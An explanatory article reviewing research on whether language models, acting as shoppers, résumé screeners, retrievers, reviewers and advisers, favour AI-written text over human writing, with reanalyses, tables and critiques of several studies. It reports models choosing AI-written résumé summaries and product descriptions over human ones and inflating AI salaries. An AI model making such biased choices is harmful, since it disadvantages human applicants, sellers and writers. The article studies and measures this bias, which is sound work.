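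Six people per type of item is a small baseline, and Laurito and colleagues call it preliminary. The assistants weren't real customers, and they could say they had no preference, which the models were not supposed to do. Other studies show that human preferences depend heavily on who is judging. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked trained writers and AI models to imitate 50 acclaimed authors. When the models worked only from a prompt, expert judges preferred the human version in 82.7% of blind comparisons, while lay judges consistently preferred the AI version. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators compared AI answers with real answers from an online platform. They found the AI answer less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons but still preferred it in 60.4%.

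Real shoppers may like AI descriptions more than the research assistants did. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports field experiments in which an online retailer added AI-written text to the human-written descriptions on its product pages. Sales rose by 6.5% for products whose original description had fewer than 50 words and did not change significantly for products with longer descriptions. Because the retailer kept the human text, the experiments show that shoppers benefit from more information, but not whether they prefer AI or human writing.

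A larger human panel could easily erase the gaps for papers and films. To erase the gap for products, it would have to reverse the first panel's preference and strongly favor GPT-4's descriptions. Even if people chose those descriptions 60% of the time, a gap of 29 points would remain.

The experiment doesn't show how strong the preference is in practical terms. Both descriptions were of the same product, so the model's imaginary client lost nothing whichever one it chose, and the result can't show whether models have a taste of the kind Becker described. An agent that uses the prose to choose between equal products is a much smaller problem than one that will pay more for a worse product because an AI described it. Researchers could distinguish the two by discounting the human-described product and measuring how large the discount must be before the model switches.

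### How position bias can hide a preference

In the runs that Laurito and colleagues used to measure position bias, Llama picked the first option in 73% of its product choices, and GPT-4 did so in 73% of its film choices. Qwen picked the first option in only 40% of its paper choices.

Showing each pair in both orders stops a model's habit of picking the first option from creating a false preference for AI text, but the habit can still hide a real one. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that picks the first option 80% of the time whatever the texts are. In the remaining 20%, it responds to the texts and picks the AI-written one nine times in ten. The automatic choices split evenly between AI and human text because each was first half the time, so they add 40 percentage points to the AI share, and the other choices add 18. The total of 58% looks like a mild preference, even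 though the model chose AI text 90% of the time when it responded to the texts.

The hidden preference is at most 90%. A model may choose by order just in the pairs where it sees little difference between the texts, in which case 58% fairly summarizes how it chooses.

Żatuchin measured how often the order of the options decided the model's choice, using the 27 runs for which the public data record position. In the median run, the model chose the same position both times for 40% of the items, and this share ranged from 8% to 84% across runs. When GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's film summaries, it chose the second option about nine times in ten. Leaving out the items that order decided changed a run's AI share by 14.5 points on average, so a figure for one model judging another's text is not very reliable. Averages over many pairs of models are more reliable.

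### The exchange in PNAS

In a letter to the journal, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) questioned whether the experiment had measured group bias. The models were not told who had written each text, so they may have been responding to stylistic regularities that current models favour. Human texts, especially amateur ones, may also be less polished than AI texts with the same content. Yu argued that if models have learned what effective communication looks like, their preference may reflect efficiency rather than prejudice.

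Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered the point about polish in *Reply to Yu et al*. They wrote that the human texts were mostly by experts, since online sellers often hire professional writers and academics take trouble over their abstracts. That is true of sellers in general, but nobody checked it for these 109 listings. A better answer is that the human judges preferred the sellers' descriptions, so any lack of polish didn't put them off.

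On efficiency, Kulveit and colleagues asked, in effect, who the writing is meant to be effective for. If AI prose works better only on AI readers, calling it effective just redescribes the bias. This argument is convincing for products but less so for abstracts, where GPT-4's prose also worked on people.

They conceded more about identity, accepting that the models could be described as reacting to a style typical of AI text, with a halo effect that carries over from the prose to the product. They maintained that this is still an error, because style is poor evidence of a product's quality, and that it harms human sellers just as much. The concession does little to weaken their warning about that harm, but it removes most of the evidence the experiment might have provided on whether models are loyal to AI systems as a group.

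### A shared taste

If models prefer AI-written text, each might prefer its own most. The same five models both wrote and chose the descriptions, so Żatuchin used the existing data to check this in October 2026. The reanalysis recalculated the results for all 75 combinations of writer, chooser and item type from the researchers' public records, which contained 21,828 valid choices, and every result matched the published figure.

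Models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from each writer's appeal and each chooser's general preference for AI text. The 95% interval for this own-model premium runs from −0.8 to 4.6 points, so the data are compatible with no premium. Żatuchin also tested the result by shuffling which chooser counted as each writer's "own" model. Of the 120 possible assignments of the five models, 17 gave a premium at least as large as the real one.

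The premium was +0.013 for products and −0.010 for papers. Films came closest to an exception, with a premium of +0.054 that only 8 of the 120 arrangements matched. But the film data were the least stable. GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's film summaries in three runs and chose the AI text 54%, 66% and 70% of the time, while the number of unusable answers rose from 22 to 142 out of 500. Treating every choice as independent would have produced a highly significant premium, mostly because of the films. Żatuchin rejects that analysis because the results for different pairs of models varied about four times as much as random variation in individual choices would explain.

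Position bias could have hidden models' extra preference for their own text if they relied on order more when judging it. One model, Llama, did this with its product descriptions. Order decided 72% of the items when Llama judged them, compared with 26% when the other models did. In the raw figures, Llama chose its own descriptions 19.5 percentage points less often than the others did, but among the items that order didn't decide, it chose them 1.9 points more often. Mixtral showed the opposite pattern and GPT-4 showed little difference, so the effects roughly cancelled out, though this check covers only four sets of texts.

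The models' shared preference for AI-written text is far larger than any preference they have for their own. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones between 77% and 95% of the time, and GPT-3.5's between 55% and 76%. The model that wrote a text chose it more often than any other model did in only 4 of 15 cases. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only two from the same company, chose each other's texts slightly less often than expected. That seems to conflict with the family bias found in other studies, but a single pair of models is too little evidence to be sure.

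Żatuchin found a different result, an own-model premium of 14.8 points, in data from an experiment by Tan and colleagues (2024). In that experiment, four models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from a collection and one written by a model. But a passage that a model writes to answer a question contains the answer that model would already give, so the model may have favoured the passage for agreeing with that answer. In the product experiment, the models had no existing answer for a description to agree with.

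With these data, the reanalysis would almost certainly have detected a premium of 5 points, but it provides little evidence about one below 3 or 4. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, each wrote one text per item, and the wording of the questions never varied. Żatuchin declares a commercial interest as the head of Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands. Whether models share the same preferences matters to such a business, because if they do, a company can write one text that appeals to all of them. The data come from other researchers and are public, so anyone who doubts the result can recompute it.

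### A bias toward AI, or toward a style

The scope test cannot distinguish loyalty to AI systems from a taste that all five models share. Llama chose descriptions by GPT-4, a competitor's product, over descriptions by people, and the pattern held across five models from four companies and hundreds of human authors. Loyalty to AI systems as a class would produce these choices, but so would a learned preference for the same style, even if the models had no idea of a class.

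The disagreement is partly about definitions. Laurito and colleagues define discrimination as choices that depend on the candidates' identity but not on any other relevant factor. A shared taste for AI prose would qualify, even if the chooser had no concept of the group. Tajfel and Turner's stricter definition also requires the chooser to identify with a group, and the experiment doesn't show that the models did.

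Several findings favour the style explanation. Models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 89% of the time but GPT-3.5's only 66%. Both are AI systems, so loyalty to AI as a class gives no obvious reason for the difference. Models of that generation were also poor at recognising AI prose, which makes it less likely that they favoured GPT-4's descriptions because these were easier to recognise as AI-written. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave 72 models single documents and asked who had written them. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, was right about the prose 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Recognition could still play a part, because comparing two texts is easier than judging one, and a model might respond to a difference that it can't report when asked.

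The preference also seems to depend on the kind of writing. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), models compared human and AI versions of literary passages and chose the AI version about half the time when the passages were unlabelled. If the models could recognise the AI versions, a bias toward AI systems as a class should have led them to favour those versions. A preference for the usual style of AI assistants would not have had this effect if the AI was imitating a literary style. Position bias might also have pulled the results toward 50%, so the evidence is only moderately strong.

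Laurito and colleagues also suggest that the models may be reacting more to the human texts than to the AI ones. Some people's writing carries traces of their class, ethnicity or first language, which AI prose mostly lacks. If models rate texts lower for those traces, the apparent bias against humans is partly an ordinary social bias against some humans. The researchers suspect that both biases play a part, but they can't tell from their data how much each contributes.

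### Tests on newer models

Newer models could have a concept of AI-written text. In Desai and colleagues' test, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified who had written the prose 94% of the time. Removing the author's name therefore no longer hides the author, and a current model's preference in a blind test could come from recognizing the author, which was unlikely in 2024. The closest tests on recent models use tasks other than choosing products, and their results are mixed.

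*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025, since updated with models from 2026) studied peer review. For each of 100 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, an AI system built on two DeepSeek models wrote a paper on the same topic. Three newer models then scored all the papers from 1 to 10. On average, GPT-5.5 scored the AI papers 0.33 points higher than the human papers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.17 higher and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.14 higher. OpenAI's model therefore favoured the DeepSeek-written papers more than DeepSeek's own model did, which fits a taste shared across models better than favouritism within a model family.

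To save money, the system that wrote the AI papers predicted the results of its experiments instead of running them, and the researchers capped the predicted improvements at those in the matching human paper. Reviewers couldn't see that the results were predicted, so on the evidence they had, the AI papers might really have looked better. Computer scientists who didn't know which papers were AI-written compared 15 pairs and preferred the human paper in 56.7% of their judgements and the AI paper in 33.3%. But these were the 15 pairs in which the model reviewers had favoured the AI paper most, and so were most likely to be mistaken. We can infer little from them about the other 85 pairs.

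In a more direct test of style, the same study had an AI model reword human papers paragraph by paragraph without changing the results. Their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 when the model had reworded 40% of the text. The research was still human, so the reviewers can't have been rewarding AI ideas, but they may have been rewarding clearer writing.

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) also had models review ICLR papers, but found no significant sign that they were more lenient toward papers because AI had helped write them. The AI reviewers gave higher scores than human reviewers did, especially to weak papers. AI-assisted papers were more common among the weak ones, so they appeared to get special favour. Greater leniency toward weak papers doesn't explain Li and colleagues' result, however, because it can narrow the gap between a weak paper and a strong one but can't put the weak one ahead.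 Li and colleagues also used papers written entirely by AI, while the 2026 study used papers that people had written with AI help.

Short stories give a result closer to the original one. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 stories from a Reddit writing forum with 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human readers rated the stories on 11 qualities without knowing who or what had written them. Their ratings differed significantly on only two, both in favour of the AI stories. A single open-weight model (one that anyone can download) rated the AI stories significantly higher on all 11.

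Laurito and colleagues define bias as a preference for AI text beyond the preference humans show. By that definition, the judge was biased on nine of the 11 qualities. On novelty, for example, it rated the AI stories 0.70 points higher than the human ones on a five-point scale, while people rated them 0.15 points higher. On creativity, the two gaps were almost the same, at 0.10 and 0.11. But the judge gave the human stories 4.90 out of 5 for creativity, which left the AI stories almost no room to score higher, so the true difference could be larger. *StoryAlign* (2026) reports a similar weakness in reward models, which score texts during the training of other models. They picked the better story less reliably when a human had written it and an AI had written its rival than when AIs had written both.

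The strongest evidence against a general preference for AI text comes from summaries. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models summarise documents from five collections, then rank these summaries alongside human-written ones. The study excluded each model's judgments of its own summaries. The human summaries beat each model's summaries in 70% to 95% of comparisons. Human judges also preferred the human summaries, in 66% to 90% of comparisons, so the models if anything favoured human writing slightly more than people did.

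These judges still showed some preference for AI prose. They rated the human summaries as more informative and faithful to the source, but rated several models' summaries as equal or slightly better on coherence and conciseness. The judges were told to score each of these qualities separately before ranking the summaries, whereas a model choosing between two descriptions of the same product has little to judge except the prose. A preference for AI style may therefore have the most influence when a model has nothing else to judge by. The experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this, including the age of the models. A direct test would give current models the original product pairs twice, once with the short question that Laurito and colleagues used and once with a list of qualities to score and the product's specifications to check the descriptions against.

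## Hiring, search and advice that favour AI

An applicant can lose a job when an employer's software prefers someone else's prose, whereas a shopper loses nothing when an agent chooses between two descriptions of the same product. Many applicants now write their résumés with language models, and many employers use language models to screen them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested what happens when the same model does both.

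### Résumé screening

The researchers started with 2,245 résumés that job seekers in 24 occupations had put on LiveCareer, a résumé-building site, before language models were widely used. They removed each applicant's short opening summary and had nine models each write a replacement based on the rest of the résumé. Each model then saw only its own summary and the applicant's, unlabelled and in random order, and chose the stronger one.

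Two summaries of one career can still differ in quality. To allow for this, Xu and colleagues used software to measure each summary's length, vocabulary, tone and grammar, and how closely it matched the rest of the résumé. A regression then estimated how often a model would choose its own summary if all these measures were equal. It produces a number β for each model, and

bias = (*e*^β − 1) / (*e*^β + 1).

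For OpenAI's GPT-4o, β is 2.305, which makes the odds about ten to one that it chooses its own summary. This means it has about a 91% chance of choosing its own summary and a 9% chance of choosing the other, and the bias is the difference, 82 percentage points. A model that chose its own text 82% of the time would have a bias of only 64 points.

In a second test, the models only polished the applicant's own summary, under instructions not to add or remove anything. The table gives the bias, in percentage points, that the June 2026 revision of the study implies for each test.

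| Judge | New summary | Polished summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 78 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 64 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 | 54 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 67 | 63 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −1 | −6 |

The figures have changed between versions. In August 2025 the range for the major models was 68 to 88 points, and Xu and colleagues reported 68% to 92% in their conference abstract that October. The top six rows now range from 67 to 82.

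The first column probably still overstates the bias, because the new summaries had advantages that the statistics can't fully remove. A model wrote its summary after reading the whole résumé, so it could include a degree or a language that the applicant had mentioned only further down, and the judge saw only the summaries. The models also had to write between 30 and 80 words. The applicants' summaries ranged from 3 to 1,216 words, and a quarter had 32 or fewer, so even an unbiased judge could prefer a model's summary to a very short one because it said more about the applicant's career.

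With the polished summaries, which make a fairer comparison, the bias fell by 33 points for GPT-4o and 31 for Qwen, but by only 4 for GPT-4-turbo. One example in the paper may show why. The summary of an applicant with 20 years in customer service begins with "Dedicated, Driven, and Dynamic". GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen kept those words, while GPT-4-turbo, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 replaced them with "results-oriented" or "results-driven". The three models that replaced them also kept the most bias, at 63 to 69 points, compared with 47 to 54 for the other three. This single example is consistent with judges responding to the stock phrases of AI prose, and with some models adding more of them than others.

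Polishing may also have made the summaries better, which only human readers could check. Xu and colleagues recruited 18 people to compare summaries without knowing who had written them, but each comparison covered only 30 pairs, too few to show much. In the August 2025 version, the estimate of how far DeepSeek favoured its own summaries over Llama's, adjusted for the human judgements, had a 95% interval from −22 to +39 points.

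### Its own text or any AI's

Despite the paper's title, much of this preference may not be for the judge's own text. In the regression estimates, GPT-4o chose DeepSeek's new summaries over its own 59% of the time. It also preferred both DeepSeek's and Llama's polished summaries to its own. Llama 3.3 had no clear preference between its own new summaries and the other two models'. Only DeepSeek favoured its own new summaries over both rivals', by 12 points against GPT-4o's and 16 against Llama's. It favoured them over the applicants' summaries by 72 points.

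This resembles the shared taste that Żatuchin found in the product data. The résumé study doesn't test for a shared taste directly, because no judge compared an applicant's summary with one written by another company's model. But GPT-4o nearly always ranked its own summary above the applicant's, and usually ranked DeepSeek's above its own. If its choices are consistent, it would rank DeepSeek's above the applicant's too.

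If the models share a preference for AI-written text, applicants can get the advantage by using almost any leading model, and those who write their own applications are at a disadvantage. Applicants would need to guess which model the employer uses only if each model favoured just its own writing.

### Shortlists and remedies

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated a shortlist 30 times for each of the 24 occupations. In each round, they entered five applicants twice, once with the applicant's own summary and once with a summary written by the model acting as judge, which was GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 3.3. The judge then picked four of the ten entries. An unbiased judge would pick two of each kind on average. Averaged over the three judges, the AI-written summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The gap was widest for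 sales and accounting and narrowest for car and agricultural work.

Read as a ratio, 60% means that AI-written summaries took about 2.5 of the four places and human-written ones about 1.5. That is a real handicap for human writers, but much smaller than the head-to-head results would suggest. Each round included five AI-written summaries, so a judge that chose only on prose would have filled all four places with them. The judge probably chose some human-written summaries because the applicants themselves differed, which gave it more than prose to compare. A screener that reads whole résumés would have even more to compare.

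The simulated pool also differs from a real one, where nobody competes against an AI-written version of their own application. If most applicants use a language model, they compete mainly with each other, so using one gives them less of an advantage. Applicants who don't use one are then worse off than in the simulation.

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was an instruction telling the judge not to consider or infer whether a human or an AI had written the résumés, and to assess only the quality of the content. It cut Llama's bias from 79 to 30 points, but GPT-4o's only from 82 to 61 and DeepSeek's from 72 to 60. The researchers designed the instruction to interfere with self-recognition, which they consider a plausible cause of the bias. The results can't confirm that cause, because telling the judge to focus on content might by itself weaken a preference for a certain style.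 Self-recognition also doesn't easily explain GPT-4o's preference for DeepSeek's summaries.

The second remedy was a majority vote among the judge and the two smallest Llama models. This reduced the bias to 30 points for GPT-4o, 23 for Llama and 29 for DeepSeek. Much of the improvement may be noise, although this looks like the better remedy. If each small model simply flipped a coin, at least one would agree with the large judge 75% of the time, and the panel would overrule the judge in the other 25% of cases. That would halve any bias, whatever its cause, but it would also halve the judge's advantage over guessing. A judge that picked the better résumé 90% of the time would become a panel that picked it 70% of the time. The smallest model does seem to have chosen almost at random, since the measured features of the text explained almost none of its choices. An employer considering this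 remedy should first check how well the panel does when one applicant is clearly stronger.

### Search systems

Before an agent or a person can compare texts, a search system has to find them. Many search systems use a dense retriever, a model that converts the question and each passage in a collection into lists of numbers. It then ranks the passages by how closely their numbers match the question's.

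In 2024 Dai and colleagues reported that these retrievers rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning, and called the effect source bias. Their test collections mixed human passages with rewrites of each one by Meta's Llama 2. Wang and colleagues later proposed that retrievers give higher relevance scores to text with low perplexity, meaning text that is more predictable to a language model. This would favour machine-written passages, which usually have lower perplexity.

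Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, repeated the test on four retrievers and got the same result. But all four had been trained on MS MARCO, a large general collection of questions and passages that most developers use to improve their retrievers. To test whether that training caused the bias, Xion and Nejdl took retrievers trained only on unlabelled or automatically generated data and trained them further on different texts.

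The table follows one of these, Contriever, on a collection called NQ320K, which has about 110,000 passages in a human and a machine version. It shows how often the top search result was the right passage in each version. The score is the difference between the two rates as a percentage of their average, and a positive score favours human text. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the sum instead, which would halve every score.)

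| Contriever's training | Human version on top | Machine version on top | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled text only | 23.5% | 19.6% | +17.7 |
| Then MS MARCO | 25.9% | 32.5% | −22.6 |
| Then NQ320K, human passages | 41.7% | 14.6% | +96.4 |
| Then NQ320K, machine passages | 22.1% | 36.7% | −49.7 |

The last two rows start from the same retriever, use the same collection, and differ only in the wording of the training passages. That difference changes a strong preference for human text into a clear preference for machine text.

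Xion and Nejdl ran this comparison on four retrievers and two collections. In all eight cases, the retriever favoured human text less after training on machine passages than after training on the human originals. Contriever's reversal was the largest. On NQ320K, two of the other retrievers were close to neutral after training on machine passages, and the third still favoured human text, with a score of +16.1.

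Retrievers also don't simply come to prefer the kind of text they train on. People wrote the passages in MS MARCO, yet after training on it the retrievers favoured machine text in seven of the eight cases. Xion and Nejdl say that this training consistently shifts rankings toward machine text, which slightly overstates their results. In three of the eight cases it shifted rankings toward human text, either weakening the retriever's preference for machine text or leaving it favouring human text. Training on the human passages in the other collection, SciFact, which consists of scientific documents, left three of the four retrievers preferring machine text. It is still unknown why some human writing has this effect.

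Familiarity doesn't seem to explain why retrievers favour AI text. Xion and Nejdl measured how predictable each passage was to the retriever itself, then checked whether the more predictable version of a passage also got the higher relevance score. It did about half the time, as expected by chance, and only 42.2% of the time for the original Contriever on SciFact. Retrievers don't normally predict words, so the researchers had to attach a word-predicting component from another model, which may not work well on a retriever whose internal representations have changed in training. Still, the result conflicts with the simple idea that machines favour whatever they find predictable, though that idea fits LLM judges somewhat better.

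A retriever such as Contriever has no concept of itself and no persona as an AI assistant. It doesn't generate text, so it wrote none of the machine passages it came to rank higher. Identification with a group therefore can't explain its preference. A preference for machine-written text can arise from training alone, and a change in the training text can reverse it. GPT-4o's preference for AI-written résumés may have a different cause, since GPT-4o was trained on a great deal of text about AI systems and can describe itself as one.

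The cause makes little difference to someone whose web page drops in the rankings. Xion and Nejdl warn of a feedback loop. As machine-written text spreads online, developers will train retrievers on more of it, and those retrievers may then rank human writing even lower.

### Advice about AI

*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) uses the term "pro-AI bias" differently, to mean a tendency to recommend AI as a field. The researchers asked models for ranked lists of five things to study, invest in, work in or build a company around, using prompts that didn't mention AI. In the latest version, which covers 11 models, AI appeared in 75% of the lists. An earlier version with 17 models breaks the results down by topic. "Closed" models are those whose developers don't release the weights, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

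| Topic | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Startup ideas | 100% | 93% |
| What to study | 99% | 96% |
| Where to work | 84% | 60% |
| What to invest in | 70% | 52% |

When the closed models included AI, they usually put it first. Its average position ranged from 1.00 for startups to 1.54 for investments. The investment figure is surprising because some of those questions asked for asset classes or portfolio strategies, and AI is neither.

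There is no correct list to compare these with, so it is hard to say how much AI would be too much. Trabelsi and colleagues point out that the International Monetary Fund is more cautious about AI investments than the models are. The wording of the questions also matters. The published investment and study questions all ask what is best "right now", "these days" or the like, which encourages models to name whatever is in fashion. A question about what to study for a forty-year career might produce a different list.

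Salary estimates can be checked against actual wages. For the earlier version of their paper, Trabelsi and colleagues took job titles and wages from the records US employers file when they apply to hire skilled foreign workers. They had each model estimate the wages for 2,000 titles, and compared AI and non-AI titles within the same occupation, place and industry. If a model's estimates are 10% too high for ordinary jobs and 20% too high for AI jobs, its AI premium is 10 percentage points. The premium averaged 10.3 points for the four closed models, from about 5 for xAI's Grok to 13 for Claude, and 4.2 points for the open-weight models.

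The matching may have missed differences between the jobs, such as seniority, so the latest version includes a test in which only the job title changes. An AI title raised the estimated salary by 10.17%, which shows that the title itself affects the estimate. The higher estimate could still be right, because an AI job may well pay more than a similar job without AI in the title. The evidence that the estimates are wrong comes from the comparison with recorded wages. Part of that error could come from what counts as pay, since published figures for AI jobs often include shares and bonuses that a wage filing leaves out.

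Economists would call overestimating a salary a false belief rather than a taste, and accurate wage data in the prompt might well correct it.

### AI as a subject and AI systems as a group

Favouring AI as a subject is different from favouring AI systems, although Trabelsi and colleagues make this bias sound related to self-preference when they describe models as elevating "the domain that produced them". When a model tells a student to learn machine learning, the student gets the career and the salary. No AI system gains from the advice, and the student may later write regulations that restrict AI systems. People often recommend AI shares and AI degrees without any loyalty to machines. Conversely, a model could give contracts to AI agents over equally good human freelancers and still advise every student to become a nurse.

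Hype explains the advice more simply. The models' training text includes years of articles calling AI the most promising field to study and the best-paid to work in. A model that has learned what usually follows "most promising fields right now" will put AI near the top, even with no stake in AI's success. A model trained only on text written before 2000 would probably recommend internet companies for the same reason. Hype would also explain the salary errors, because articles about AI pay tend to feature the highest offers. It doesn't directly explain why closed models favour AI more than open-weight ones do. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that companies' later training may reward answers that sound modern, but they can't test this without access to the training data.

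Unflattering questions, such as which investments are most overvalued, can help distinguish loyalty to AI from hype. A model that mentions AI because its training text does should also mention it in answer to these questions, while a model loyal to AI would tend to leave it out.

Trabelsi and colleagues ran an experiment along these lines in the earlier version of the study. They measured how close the names of 14 academic fields were to phrases such as "The leading academic discipline" and "The most disappointing academic discipline" in the internal representations of 12 open-weight models. "Artificial Intelligence" was on average the closest field to the flattering, neutral and unflattering phrases alike. They conclude that AI is unusually central in these models, whether the associations are favourable or not. Hype about AI would explain this better than loyalty to it.

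However, the models may simply have placed longer names closer to the longer phrases. The five fields nearest to AI all have two-word names (earth science, computer science, and mechanical, electrical and civil engineering), while the eight furthest away, from archaeology to physics, all have one-word names. Few people would say that earth science gets more hype than economics. If name length explains the result, the experiment provides little evidence about pro-AI bias.

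The salary errors could also become harder to detect over time. Trabelsi and colleagues warn that if applicants ask a model what an AI job pays and employers use the same model to set offers, both may settle on the inflated figure. Recorded wages would then rise toward the model's estimate, and the model would score as more accurate in later tests.

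## When the judge is told who wrote the text

Source labels are the clearest test of group favouritism because they change who the judge believes wrote a text without changing the text itself. A judge loyal to AI systems should score a paragraph higher when it believes an AI wrote it. In most experiments, models have instead scored the same text lower when it was labelled as AI-written.

The test depends on the judge believing the label, and a current model that recognises AI prose may notice when a label is false. Disbelief would usually make the label's effect look too small rather than reverse it.

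### Crossing true and stated authorship

Suppose that a judge scores two letters of complaint out of ten, one by a person and one by a chatbot, and sees each letter under both labels:

| | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Person's letter | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Chatbot's letter | 7.6 | 7.0 |

The human label adds 0.6 points to either letter (along the rows), and the chatbot's letter scores 0.6 points higher under either label (down the columns). So the judge prefers the chatbot's writing but also favors text labeled as human. An evaluator who used only correct labels would see 7.0 for both letters and find no bias. One who used no labels would probably notice only the preference for the chatbot's letter.

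Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, found this pattern in trust ratings of health advice. They took 150 health questions with answers by human professionals, had GPT-4o write a second set of answers, and asked experts to check that the two sets were comparable in length, format and relevance. Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, rated how much they trusted each answer. All eight trusted an answer more when it was labeled as human-written, though the difference wasn't significant for every model. All eight also trusted GPT-4o's answers more than the professionals' answers, regardless of the label.

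Forty people without medical training did the same task and showed both tendencies. On a five-point scale, they rated answers 0.13 points higher when the label said a human wrote them, and 0.23 points higher when GPT-4o had actually written them. The study didn't check whether the advice was medically sound, so GPT-4o's answers may simply have been better.

Loyalty to AI systems could explain why the models preferred GPT-4o's answers, but not why they trusted the same answers less under an AI label. A preference for a certain writing style fits both results, because a judge can prefer a style without favoring the author. The direction of the bias may therefore depend on disclosure. An AI-written report could benefit from its style when its source is undisclosed and lose some of that advantage when a law or platform requires a label.

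Sun and colleagues also measured attention in six open-weight models. Attention is roughly how heavily a model draws on each part of its input when it produces an answer. Per word, the label received more attention than the health advice, especially when the label was "human". But a dummy label that named no author received the most attention, so attention is a poor measure of trust. The models' uncertainty is more informative. They were less certain of their ratings under the AI label than under the human label or the dummy, which suggests that the word "AI" disturbs their judgement. Sun and colleagues caution that these internal signals accompany the label effect but may not cause it.

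### Choosing between labelled texts

Labels matter far more when a judge has to choose between two texts. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one quarrel on a bus in 99 styles. They picked 30 of the styles from Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite a plain version of the story in each. In the main experiment, 556 people and 13 models chose which of the two versions better matched the named style. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's version.

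| Labels | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels raised the share choosing GPT-4's version by 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 among models. Each figure compares swapped labels with correct ones, so it includes the label's effect in both directions. Compared with no labels, the models chose GPT-4's version 20 points less often when the labels were correct and 15 points more often when they were swapped.

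One of the original labels named Queneau, a celebrated author, and the other said "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", so the judges could have been responding to fame. Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the model experiment with the labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and again with "written by a human" and "written by an award-winning AI". Both times, the effect was about as large as with the original labels.

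A second experiment showed that the effect didn't depend on GPT-4. Fourteen models each wrote their own versions and judged all the versions, and swapping the labels moved their choices by 25.8 points on average. The effect ranged from 70 points in favour of the human label to almost 7 points against it, depending on which model judged and which wrote.

A judge may treat the label as evidence of quality, as in Phelps's model of discrimination. If it expects people to write better literary pastiche, it would rely on the label most when it can't assess the text itself. One of Queneau's exercises is a lipogram that bans the letter "e". Wright's translation follows the rule, while GPT-4's version breaks it nine times. Models chose the faulty version 29% of the time under its true label but 64% of the time when the label credited a human. Some praised it for leaving out the letter. People chose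 it less often under the human label (18%, against 39% under the true label), but each group had just over 30 people, so the drop could be due to chance.

People can easily check a lipogram, but language models are poor at spotting individual letters, so the text gave them little evidence to judge by. The exercise in a "feminine" voice gave them strong evidence. Without labels, they chose GPT-4's version once in 39 tries. Labels changed their choices little, and they chose it 10% of the time when the labels were correct and 18% when they were swapped.

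The reasons the models gave are hard to explain as inference from a weak signal. In the science-fiction exercise, GPT-4o Mini praised Queneau's version for its imaginative setting when the labels were correct, but criticised it as absurd when it was labelled as AI-written. A judge using the label to fill in missing information would be expected to rate the text lower, not to treat a merit as a defect. But as Haverals and Martin acknowledge, models may choose on other grounds and rationalise the choice in their explanations.

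### Scoring texts one at a time

Label effects are much smaller when a judge scores a single text. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) preregistered a set of hypotheses and changed only the filename. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon rated writing quality from 0 to 10 under filenames such as "Document_from_Sergey" and "Document_from_ChatGPT". The first study used four documents that Popov had written without AI help, and each model scored each document 152 times under each filename. The second used 90 texts written by models from the three companies that made the judges.

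The table shows how much a name changed the score. The figures for the human-written texts follow from the comparisons that Popov published.

| Judge | Human texts: Sergey vs no name | Human texts: AI names vs no name | Human texts: AI names vs Sergey | AI texts: AI names vs human names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.12 | −0.03 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0.00 | −0.12 |
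| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.09 | −0.16 | −0.25 | −0.13 |

All three models scored the AI-written texts slightly higher under human names than under AI names. GPT and Gemini did so for all 30 topics, and Claude for 26.

On the human-written texts, Claude gave files with AI names and files with the human name, Sergey, equal scores on average, whereas the other models preferred the human name. Popov concludes that Claude prefers AI-labelled writing, because it scored the AI names 0.12 points higher in the comparison Popov had registered. But that comparison sets the AI names against an average of Sergey and the plain filename, and the difference arose because Claude scored the file without a name lower than the files with one.

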